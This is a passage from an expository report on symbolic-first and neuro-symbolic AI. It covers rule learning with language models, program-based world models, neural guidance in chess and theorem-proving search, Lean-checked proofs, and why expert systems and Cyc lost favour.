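In practice it holds only approximately. With five variables there are few enough graphs to calculate the exact arrow probabilities, and across 20 simulated datasets JSP-GFN's estimates had a correlation of 0.998 with them. The best of the seven other methods reached 0.82. Results on real data were mixed. On 4,200 measurements of 11 proteins, JSP-GFN underestimated the probabilities of the graphs it sampled, and it predicted unseen data slightly worse than an older sampling method. On 61 genes, it predicted unseen data much better than the two older methods compared.

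The output is a collection of graphs, which is harder to take in than a single "best" graph but shows how uncertain each arrow is. If 70 of 100 sampled graphs contain an arrow from one protein to another, the arrow has a probability of about 0.7. The arrows may not explain much, though, because in the experiments on real data a small neural network computed each variable's probabilities from its parents. The graph therefore shows which proteins depend on which, but not how.

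### Rules in ordinary words

Logic learners and graph learners need a fixed list of symbols, but a language model can propose rules about things that are not on any list, such as whether a headline sounds surprising. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose rules and logistic regression, an old statistical method, to weight each rule.

The language model first reads a random sample of labelled examples and proposes a handful of rules. It then judges every training example by each rule separately, answering +1 if the rule points to a yes, −1 if it points to a no, and 0 if the rule doesn't apply. RLIE discards rules that apply to fewer than 20% of the examples. For the remaining rules it fits

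p(yes) = 1/(1 + e^−s), with s = b + Σ β_j z_j,

where z_j is the judgment for rule j, β_j is its weight and b is a constant. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes those of unhelpful rules to exactly zero. RLIE then shows the language model the 20 examples with the largest errors and asks for revised or additional rules. It keeps at most ten rules and repeats the process until the results on separate validation data stop improving.

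An early rule for predicting which of two tweets got more retweets favoured tweets that stress novelty or urgency, but its weight fell to zero in the first round. After the language model received some of the prediction errors, it generated a rule that clear tweets do better in news contexts, and later a rule that a personal voice helps when it seems authentic. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70% over three rounds.

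Yang and colleagues tested RLIE on six tasks. The table gives test accuracy in percent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model. For the last column, they gave the language model the finished rules and weights in a prompt and let it make the decision itself.

| Task | RLIE | Best other method | Model decides, given rules and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | 70.9 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Signs of stress in posts | 82.3 | 80.5 | 77.9 |
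| Headline engagement | 67.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| Citation impact of papers | 64.6 | 62.5 | 55.2 |
| AI-written text | 90.7 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Retweets | 65.7 | 63.5 | 62.5 |

RLIE came first on all six tasks, though on citations and retweets its closest rival was the same language model answering directly, without rules. The last column is more relevant to symbolic-first design, because the language model had the same rules as the formula and did worse with them every time. On five of the six tasks, it did worse with the rules and weights in the prompt than with the rules alone. The model was good at proposing rules but apparently poor at adding up the evidence from them, which the formula does in one line of arithmetic.

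The finished rule sets can be very short. For headlines, RLIE ended with three rules, about surprising outcomes (weight 0.039), relatable situations (0.005) and urgency (0). If the constant is close to zero, a reader can see that the surprise rule determines the prediction for every headline it applies to, and the relatability rule matters only for the rest. But the language model still has to judge whether each new headline frames its content as surprising. These judgments are effectively neural predicates, and the trace records them but not the reasons for them. As with the duplicate rules in Markov logic, a rule with a weight of zero may still be useful.

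### Many small programs instead of one large one

A language model can also write the structure as code. WorldCoder uses one to write a Python program that predicts what an environment will do next, and to repair the program when its predictions are wrong. A planner can then use this executable world model to try out actions before taking them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finished program runs without calling the language model. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), such code is attractive because people can inspect, replay and verify it independently.

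A single program is hard to get right when the environment is complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have the language model write hundreds of small programs, each about one regularity. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, one program might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2. The name stands for "product of programmatic experts", and the system combines the programs' predictions by multiplying them:

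p(next | history) ∝ Π p_i(next | history)^θ_i,

where p_i is the prediction of program i and θ_i is its weight. The symbol ∝ means that the system rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Each program has to supply probabilities. If a program sets the velocity to −2, the system puts most of the probability on −2 and spreads a little over the other values. If a program doesn't mention a property, or its condition isn't met, every value of that property gets the same probability. Multiplying the probability of every value by the same number changes nothing after rescaling, so the skull program doesn't affect how the player walks.

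Conflicts are where the weights matter. Suppose the player can move left, move right or stand still, and two programs disagree:

| | Left | Right | Still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Program B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Combined, weights 1 and 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Combined, weights 2 and 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With equal weights, the products are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum of 0.17 gives the third row. The probability of standing still falls below 0.1 because both programs make it unlikely, whereas averaging would have left it at 0.1. With weights of 2 and 0.5, the product for moving left is 0.8² × √0.1, or about 0.202. The other two products are about 0.009 and 0.003, so program A almost completely determines the outcome. A program with a weight of 0 has no effect, since any positive number to the power of 0 is 1.

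Learning starts from a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames of play. The language model gets short excerpts, suggests in words what caused each change, and turns each suggestion into a program. A standard optimiser then finds the weights that make the recorded frames most likely. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, as in Markov logic, so the optimiser again can't get stuck on weights that are only locally best. The system deletes every program with a weight below 0.01 and repeats the cycle when the agent has collected new experience. If the language model proposes a rule that the game doesn't have, the optimiser should give it a low weight because it doesn't fit the recordings. WorldCoder has no comparable way to switch off one faulty part of its program, and its model of Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game.

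Piriyakulkij and colleagues connected both kinds of model to the same planner and compared them with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that works by trial and error without a world model. They also made a variant of each game with the objects rearranged. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the worst possible score is −21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player collected the first key.

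| Method | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned far more from little experience than its rivals did, with at most 3,000 steps of practice after the recording. It still lost at Pong by a wide margin, and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. Getting the key in Montezuma's Revenge was an achievement, because PPO never did. But the score of 100 is less reliable than it looks, because the planner succeeded in only 5 of 9 attempts on the original game and 4 of 9 on the variant, and the researchers counted repeated attempts with the same model as part of training.

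The model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's has fewer than 100. Even so, it predicted everything in the next frame correctly for only 31% of random test frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

All of this code refers to objects such as `player` and `ladder`, which PoE-World did not learn to find. A separate tool, OCAtari, identifies the objects and their positions from the game's memory. It was not reliable enough, so the researchers corrected it by hand for each game, which they say made it infeasible to test the full set of Atari games. The experiment therefore shows that a system can learn rules about symbols once people have made sure the symbols refer to the right things.

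### When nobody proposes the right rule

RLIE and PoE-World both propose rules in one step and fit their weights in another. The weakness is that fitting can only choose among the proposed rules. Bai and Xiong (2026) show this in *VisualPatchWorld* with a simulated two-joint robot arm. Their system asks a language model for six programs with different physical laws, fits the constants in each to recorded movements, and keeps the program that best predicts recordings it was not fitted to.

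The position of the fingertip depends on the joint angles through sines and cosines. One language model, Qwen3.5, proposed this law, and fitting recovered the lengths of the arm's two segments to within 3%. A planner using the program reached its goal in 84% of trials. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, treated the fingertip as a point that moves freely, an error that no choice of constants could fix. Planning with its programs succeeded in 16% of trials, no better than with a program that predicts nothing will ever change. Qwen3-Coder apparently already contained the relevant physics. Bai and Xiong had it write down 24 general mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before it saw the task, and with this list in the prompt it proposed the right law and success rose to 84%.

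A missing rule can also have little effect on prediction error. In two of the runs with Qwen3.5, the system found the same law with almost the same constants, but only one program limited how far the elbow could bend. The recorded movements rarely came near the limit, so the two programs had almost the same prediction error. Without the limit, the planner sometimes chose angles the arm can't reach. Adding the limit, which took one line of code, raised the planner's success to the level reached with the true simulator. A person reading the code might well have noticed the omission, which is some support for writing the model in a readable form.

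### Choosing once, or for every input

An engineer can read, test and freeze WorldCoder's program before anyone uses it, and every later prediction then comes from the code that the engineer checked. The same is true of a set of logical rules, or of a Bayesian network that someone has sampled with JSP-GFN and decided to use. DreamCoder searches for a new program for each task, but once it finds a program for sorting, it uses that same program on every list. PoE-World adds and removes programs as observations come in, so a review covers only the version that the reviewer saw.

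In other systems, a network chooses the structure for each input. Valkov and colleagues contrast HOUDINI with neural module networks, which answer questions about images and use the wording of each question to decide which modules to combine. "Is there a red light?" and "How many pedestrians are left of the bus?" would get different programs. Logic-LM, described earlier, also writes new formulas for every question. These systems are much more flexible, since no program written in advance could cover every question people might ask, but nobody can review the program beforehand. RLIE combines the two approaches. Its rules and weights stay fixed, while a language model judges how each rule applies to each input.

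The difference matters for monitoring. One car's network might learn from recorded drives and produce the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", while another's uses each camera frame to pick a rule from a list that includes the stopping rule and "proceed if the lane is clear". Both cars are symbolic-first by the test used here, because an explicit rule computes the action. But when a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb beside a clear lane, the second car stops under one rule and proceeds under the other, so its network decides the outcome by picking the rule. The trace would show a sensible rule applied correctly, but not why the network picked it. Checking every rule on the list would not catch a bad choice. Someone would have to check the choices while the car is moving, or add a shield that stops the car for pedestrians whatever the network picks.

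## How a neural network guides symbolic search

A system can learn the order in which to search, as well as weights and rules. In programs that play chess or prove theorems, the symbolic part defines the legal steps and checks them, and a neural network estimates which steps are promising.

### What a good ranking saves

Suppose a problem takes five steps to solve, with 30 legal options at each step. That makes 30^5, or 24.3 million, possible sequences. If a network ranks the options and the program tries the top three at each step, only 3^5, or 243, sequences remain.

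The ranking may leave out the right option. If the top three options at each step include the right one 90% of the time, they include it at all five steps with probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the program misses the solution in about four cases out of ten. Trying the top five at each step means checking 3,125 sequences, but if those five include the right option 98% of the time, the program succeeds in about 90% of cases. The program can also return to low-ranked options later, so that a bad ranking slows the search but doesn't rule out the solution.

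A network can also score unfinished attempts, so that the program can abandon the hopeless ones early. AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. Its successor AlphaZero combined both in a single network. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, adapt AlphaZero's search to theorem proving. Slightly simplified, the search at each position s picks the option a with the highest value of

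Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1),

where Q is how well the option has done so far, π is the probability the network gave it, N counts how often the search has tried an option, and c sets how much the second term matters. The sum runs over all the options b.

In an example with c = 1 and two options, the search has tried A 15 times, with an average result of 0.6, and B once, with a result of 0.5. The network gave A a probability of 0.5 and B 0.4. A's total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 4/16 = 0.725 and B's is 0.5 + 0.4 × 4/2 = 1.3, so the search tries B next. If B's average stays at 0.5, the search returns to A once it has tried B seven times in total. The network's probabilities therefore matter most at the start, and the search results gradually outweigh them.

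### Stockfish: a learned score inside an explicit search

Stockfish is an open-source chess program that plays better than any human. It uses a method called alpha-beta search to examine its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. If it has already found a move that keeps the game level, and the first reply it examines to another move wins Stockfish's queen, it drops that second move without examining the other replies. This gives the same result as the full search. In the tree of 30 options and five steps, it cuts the number of final positions examined from 24.3 million to 27,899 if the search always examines the best moves first.

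The chess engine Stockfish usually has to stop searching long before checkmate, so it needs a way to score the positions where it stops. Until 2020 it used a formula based on chess concepts, which experts had written and tuned by hand. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers then added a small neural network that starts from basic inputs, such as where the pieces stand. The network learned from the scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions, so it in effect quickly approximates the result of searching further. A typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, which saves a lot of time.

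Even so, Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the version with the network examined only about half as many positions per second. It still won 24,193 of 60,000 test games against the hand-written formula and lost 8,543. The developers kept the old formula in case it could still help the network or the search, but it never did. A repost of their code change, *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), records that deleting the formula removed about a quarter of the program's code and lowered its rating by about 2 Elo points, the difference between scoring 50% and 50.3%. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

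This is a fairly clear example of a learned component replacing hand-built knowledge, though some of that knowledge returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 added inputs about which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs about pairs of pawns.

Stockfish is still symbolic-first, because the explicit search picks the move, and a reader can still see the line of play it expects. But people could trace a low score from the old formula to a cause such as an exposed king, and the network's score doesn't break down like that. The rules of chess can't catch a bad score either, because they determine whether a move is legal, not whether it is good. In mathematics the symbolic part can check more, because a proof is correct if every step is valid.

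### AlphaGeometry: the network adds a point

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems about points, lines and circles. Its symbolic engine derives everything it can from the premises. It applies rules of the form "if X then Y" and does algebra on angles, lengths and ratios. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d.

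Many geometry proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the symbolic engine gets stuck, a language model proposes a construction, such as "let D be the midpoint of BC". The engine then runs again and deduces that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match and the proof is complete. Infinitely many points could be added, so it matters which ones the model ranks highest.

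The language model learned from problems the engine had generated. The researchers gave the engine nearly a billion random sets of premises, let it derive consequences, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. If a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, that point became an example of a useful construction. This produced about 9 million examples without using any human proofs.

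On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for top school students, the symbolic engine alone solved 14 and AlphaGeometry solved 25. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 when it kept only 8 candidate constructions at a time instead of 512, so the neural network's top suggestions were often good.

Later work makes the network look less essential. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) came within four problems of AlphaGeometry with a purely symbolic system built around Wu's method, which turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. The method gives no proof that a person could follow, so even a fully symbolic system can be unreadable. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with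 random points, and then with a hand-written preference for points that lie on lines or circles already in the figure.

| System | Neural network? | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| The same engine with older hand-written rules for adding points | No | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 (24 after a correction) |
| AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
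| Faster engine with random points | No | 25 |
| Faster engine with preferred points | No | 28 |

The comparison suggests that a good ranking helps less when the symbolic part can check attempts quickly. But it doesn't isolate the value of the language model, because the engine that Duan and colleagues built is also about 20 times faster.

The correction in the table comes from the same paper. One step in AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2020 problem assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. Duan and colleagues suspect a programming mistake. So the symbolic engine can be wrong too, but this proof was readable enough for people to find the error.

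The engine is also limited to problems that its language can express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the improved system solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. Much of the gain came from extending the language, which raised the share of problems it could express from 66% to 88%.

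### AlphaProof: the network proposes every step

AlphaProof, built by Hubert and colleagues, works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A proof in Lean is usually a series of tactics, which are small programs that each change what remains to be proved. For example, in a proof that there is a prime larger than n, one tactic might introduce p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1.

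1. Lean displays the known facts and the remaining goals.
2. The network proposes several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
3. Lean runs each tactic and rejects any that are invalid.
4. The search uses the formula above to choose which of the resulting states to explore next.
5. When no goals remain, Lean checks the whole proof again from the beginning.

If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, all of them need proofs, so the search favours the part that looks hardest. If that part can't be proved, proving the easier ones doesn't help.

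AlphaProof learned mostly from its own attempts at about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language. By the end of training, it solved around 30% of past IMO problems using only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search, which is probably the clearest evidence that the network's guidance had improved.

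At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, during which the system trained on variations of the problem. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

The network contributes more in AlphaProof than in AlphaGeometry, where the language model adds a few points to the diagram and the engine finds the deductions. AlphaProof's network writes every tactic and Lean computes its effect, although some tactics carry out long calculations themselves. AlphaProof still passes the test for a symbolic-first system because Lean can rebuild the proof from the list of tactics with the network switched off, but it passes more narrowly than AlphaGeometry.

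### From finding proofs to checking them

In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the IMO. They read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or a geometry engine. Lean became common again in 2026, mainly to check what language models had written.

In August 2026, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so this was a translation of known mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 372 new results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, writes that the results came from a general model, which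 used about three hours of heavy computing per problem. Only some of the results had Lean proofs. OpenAI retracted one result, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, a question that had been open since 1979. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds up products of entries, giving some of them a minus sign, and the permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. The minus signs allow shortcuts in computing the determinant. Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that, for the permanent, the proof shows the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Anthropic's proof came with 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's followed less than four hours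 later with 440,000.

A language model that writes a whole proof for Lean to accept or reject is not a symbolic-first system, because the model produces the output. Lean works more like the shield that blocks a car's unsafe actions. The proof is still much easier to trust, because Lean's check doesn't depend on how the model found it.

### What a checked proof guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated premises and definitions and Lean's basic axioms, provided that Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, has no relevant bug. For the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic reduced that risk by running two independent checkers. It also reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. AlphaProof's final check tests whether a proof uses only these axioms, because a proof could otherwise pass by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion.

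The premises may include unproved claims. In the Lean version of *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), some results from earlier papers appear as hypotheses, so Lean has checked only that the conclusion holds if those results are true.

Lean also can't check whether the formal statement is the one that people had in mind. *Get Permanent Results Faster by Counting Stars* (2026) presents a slightly faster way to compute the permanent, and prints its main theorem in Lean along with the definitions behind it. If someone had mistakenly included the determinant's minus signs in the definition of `permanent`, Lean would have accepted a proof of a much easier theorem under the same name. The risk is greater in fields without an established library of definitions. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) uses definitions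 that Claude wrote for such a field, and warns that they are a potential source of error even though its author inspected them. Automatic translation is also unreliable. Shortly before the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof's translator produced a correct version of only 60% of a sample of IMO problems.

Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. Axiom Math's AxiomProver puts the statement and definitions in `problem.lean` and the proof in `solution.lean`, so a mathematician can concentrate on the first file and let Lean check the second.

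A checked proof also doesn't explain why it takes the route it does. A record of AlphaProof's search might show that the network gave a tactic a probability of 0.4, but not what made the tactic look promising. Language models can write out their reasoning, but this doesn't always help. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a quantum computing theorem that OpenAI's model has since proved. He presumed the new proof was correct, partly because there was supposed to be a Lean version, but in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* he called the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

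The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also had a Lean version from the day of its release. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, described its main construction that night as "some alien craziness". She spent about three weeks studying it with other specialists and a language model before giving her first talks on how it works.

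## Why symbolic-first designs lost favour

Mathematics is unusual in that symbolic programs still do much of the checking and some of the searching. In most other parts of AI, neural networks trained end to end had overtaken symbolic methods by the mid-2010s. People have explained this in several ways: large sets of rules took too much work to maintain, writing knowledge by hand was too slow, images and speech didn't fit crisp rules, hand-built knowledge gained little from faster computers, and money and skills moved to neural networks. Some of these explanations apply to any system that runs on explicit rules, but others apply only to handwritten rules and so are not evidence against the learning methods described earlier.

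### XCON and the cost of changing rules

In the 1980s, the main commercial product of symbolic AI was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. One of the best known was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure computers. Customers could choose from so many options that most orders were unique, and somebody had to work out which parts each one needed. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* records that DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program to do this before it brought in the computer scientist John McDermott. By 1986 his system had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

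XCON worked forward from the order. If the order included a disk drive and no cabinet had room for it, a rule might add a cabinet. The extra cabinet might then trigger a rule that added a power supply, and so on until the specification was complete.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor) traces this kind of difficulty to rules whose function nobody has clearly specified. In the example, the power-supply rule depends on the cabinet rule, but nothing in the cabinet rule shows this, so an engineer who edits it could easily break the power-supply rule. DEC eventually developed a new rule language, RIME, to make XCON's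 successor easier to maintain.

The trouble may have come from the products as much as from the rules, since any description of DEC's computers would have needed constant rewriting. AT&T's program PROSE is a useful comparison, because some of the telephone equipment it configured changed almost as fast. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) describe how they kept nearly all the product knowledge in one place, as a set of simple descriptions. For example, signal packs and monitoring packs share the seven slots on one type of shelf, so the shelf's description limits the number of signal packs to 7 minus the number of monitoring packs. Product experts could read the descriptions with a little help, and the software often flagged contradictions in them as soon as someone compiled them. PROSE used the same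 descriptions to generate new orders and to check orders that customers had put together themselves.

Wright and colleagues were judging their own system, but their experience suggests that the organisation of XCON's rules caused much of the cost. A neural network would also have handled these products poorly. If half the catalogue changes in a year, a network trained on last year's orders will recommend parts that no longer exist. A new product has no past orders to train on, but an engineer can write its constraints from the drawings before the first sale.

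Expert systems were also brittle, meaning that they failed badly on cases their designers had not foreseen. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat liked to tell of a medical expert system that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had entered reddish spots as a symptom. The program had applied its rules correctly, but it had no rule to exclude cars.

Far more people talked about expert systems than used them. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) describe a program that turned astronomers' proposals into the details needed for scheduling. They say it was one of the very few rule-based expert systems to have entered operation. Enthusiasm for expert systems faded in the 1990s. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, a speaker from Cycorp, Lenat's company, said it was the last surviving large company of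 its kind.

### Cyc and the cost of writing knowledge by hand

Lenat thought that computers needed common sense to avoid mistakes like the measles diagnosis. In 1984 he launched Cyc, a project to write down in a logical language what almost everybody knows. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the examples that an apple falls if you let go of it and that an apple is not bigger than a person. Lenat expected that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would need fewer hand-written entries because it would learn more by reading, and eventually by running its own experiments.

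It was hard to foresee how much knowledge a symbolic system would need. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after melting. Its staff had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but had not thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

*Cyc*, Liu's critical history from 2025, estimates that the project produced about 30 million assertions (individual facts and rules), cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years. The table compares Cyc's growth with Lenat's expectations, using figures Liu collected from papers, talks and press reports.

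| Date | Assertions | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1 million | Cyc would be ready to learn by reading around 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million, rewritten in a new language | It would start learning by itself within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all human knowledge by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | Cyc was 95% of the way to learning by itself |
| 2022 | 30 million | Neural networks might help Cyc to read |

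Cyc's figures support the complaint that writing knowledge by hand was slow. *CYC*, Lenat's 1995 progress report, says the first million hand-written axioms took about a person-century of work. The total later doubled about every six years. At that rate, Cyc would in about 2032 reach 100 million assertions, Lenat's estimate of what a typical person knows.

But slow writing can't be the whole explanation. Cyc doubled in size after Lenat judged it nearly ready, and it still didn't learn by reading. In his last paper, published in 2023, Lenat named natural language as the remaining obstacle. Cyc could turn its own logical statements into stiff English quite early, but the reverse was much harder. In 2006, Cycorp tested a program that translated English sentences into Cyc's language, and only about half the results were correct.

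Slow reasoning was another obstacle. Lenat had chosen a very expressive logic so that Cyc could represent statements about beliefs, contexts and other statements. Searching for proofs in such a logic takes a long time, so his team wrote over a thousand specialised reasoning programs to handle common patterns faster. In 2010 the team switched off the most general reasoning program because Cyc ran faster without it.

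Lenat's defenders judge Cyc more kindly. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calls it "neither a success nor a failure" and notes that the company was still in business after almost 40 years. He also quotes Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus credits Cyc with first showing that symbolic methods can capture significant portions of common sense. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but thinks it mainly showed the need to go beyond logic.

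The best evidence for the defenders is probably a system that Cycorp built for the Cleveland Clinic, which answered doctors' queries about heart surgery. According to Lenat, the project required 120,000 new assertions, but 95% of the assertions used to answer the queries were already in Cyc. If that is right, general knowledge did carry over to a specialist subject. However, doctors had to write queries in restricted English and choose between Cyc's interpretations of them. Liu found no evidence that Cyc's common sense gave Cycorp an advantage over companies that sold ordinary database and expert-system software. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, since Cycorp kept most of Cyc secret. In 2015, Marcus himself and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it.

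### Sounds, sentences and pictures

XCON started from a list of parts and Cyc from typed statements. Systems that process images or sound have to start from raw numbers, which are very hard to write rules for. Belle and Marcus give the example of a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. There are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible images of this size, so nobody can list the ones that show a red light. A programmer could try a general rule, such as "a round, bright red patch above the road". That rule would also match a shop sign or a balloon and miss a traffic light half hidden by a branch, and each correction would have its own exceptions.

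Speech recognition was the first of these fields to change. In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a competition in which many entrants programmed in what people knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. According to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), they lost to statistical systems that used hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the sounds that make up a word. They learn from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and what each state tends to sound like.

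Recognition then means finding the words W that make P(sound | W) · P(W) as large as possible. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better than "recognise speech", with P(sound | W) of 0.003 against 0.002. If "recognise speech" is 50 times as common in ordinary text, its product is about 33 times as large, and the system picks it without needing a hand-written rule to tell the two phrases apart.

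Such a recogniser is arguably symbolic-first by this report's definition, because it computes its output with an explicit graph of sounds and words whose weights are learned. In speech, then, the statistical turn began with learned weights replacing hand-written knowledge. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, later replaced much of the graph as well and made recognition much better.

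Translation also moved from symbolic to statistical methods. One symbolic approach converted each sentence into a universal language of concepts and then into the target language. But "the ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen" have the same grammar, so the program needs information about the sizes of pens and sheep to pick the right concept. A statistical system learns from existing translations that the word for an enclosure is more likely when "sheep" is nearby. The software company ABBYY began working on the universal-language approach in the 1990s and spent over $80 million on it, but concluded by the early 2010s that it couldn't compete with Google's statistical translator.

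The turning point in image recognition came in 2012, when a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The leading rivals used learned classifiers on top of hand-designed features such as SIFT, which describes a small patch of an image in a way that stays much the same if the image is rotated or resized. Symbolic rules were already uncompetitive in image recognition by then, although people often describe the 2012 result as the defeat of symbolic AI.

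### The bitter lesson

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees the same pattern in all these fields and in board games. His essay is the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI. It rests on four historical observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
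3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computing power.

The underlying reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. A team that writes rules at a steady pace will have only ten times as many after ten years as after one. Sutton accepts that researchers could in principle both build in knowledge and exploit the extra computing, but he argues that in practice time spent on one is taken from the other, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make general methods harder to apply.

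The first observation is well supported, and XCON and Cyc are further examples. The second is too strong. XCON brought benefits quickly, but Cyc was a long-term investment that produced little in its early years. The benefit can also shrink as data grow. DeepProbLog's built-in rule for addition gave it a large lead over a plain network when training examples were scarce, but only a small one when they were plentiful.

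Stockfish fits the claim that gains from hand-built knowledge level off. Its developers deleted the hand-written scoring formula after a small network had made it useless. Olympiad geometry is a partial exception, because a fast symbolic engine with a simple hand-written preference for certain points beat AlphaGeometry. Sutton could reply that the engine won by searching more, which he recommends.

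Sutton argues for search as much as for learning. His first example is the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on massive search and, he notes, made little use of learning. Its win dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. But the program was symbolic-first, because an explicit search picked its moves. The example shows that a simple symbolic program with a lot of computing power can beat one with more built-in chess knowledge, but it isn't evidence for neural networks.

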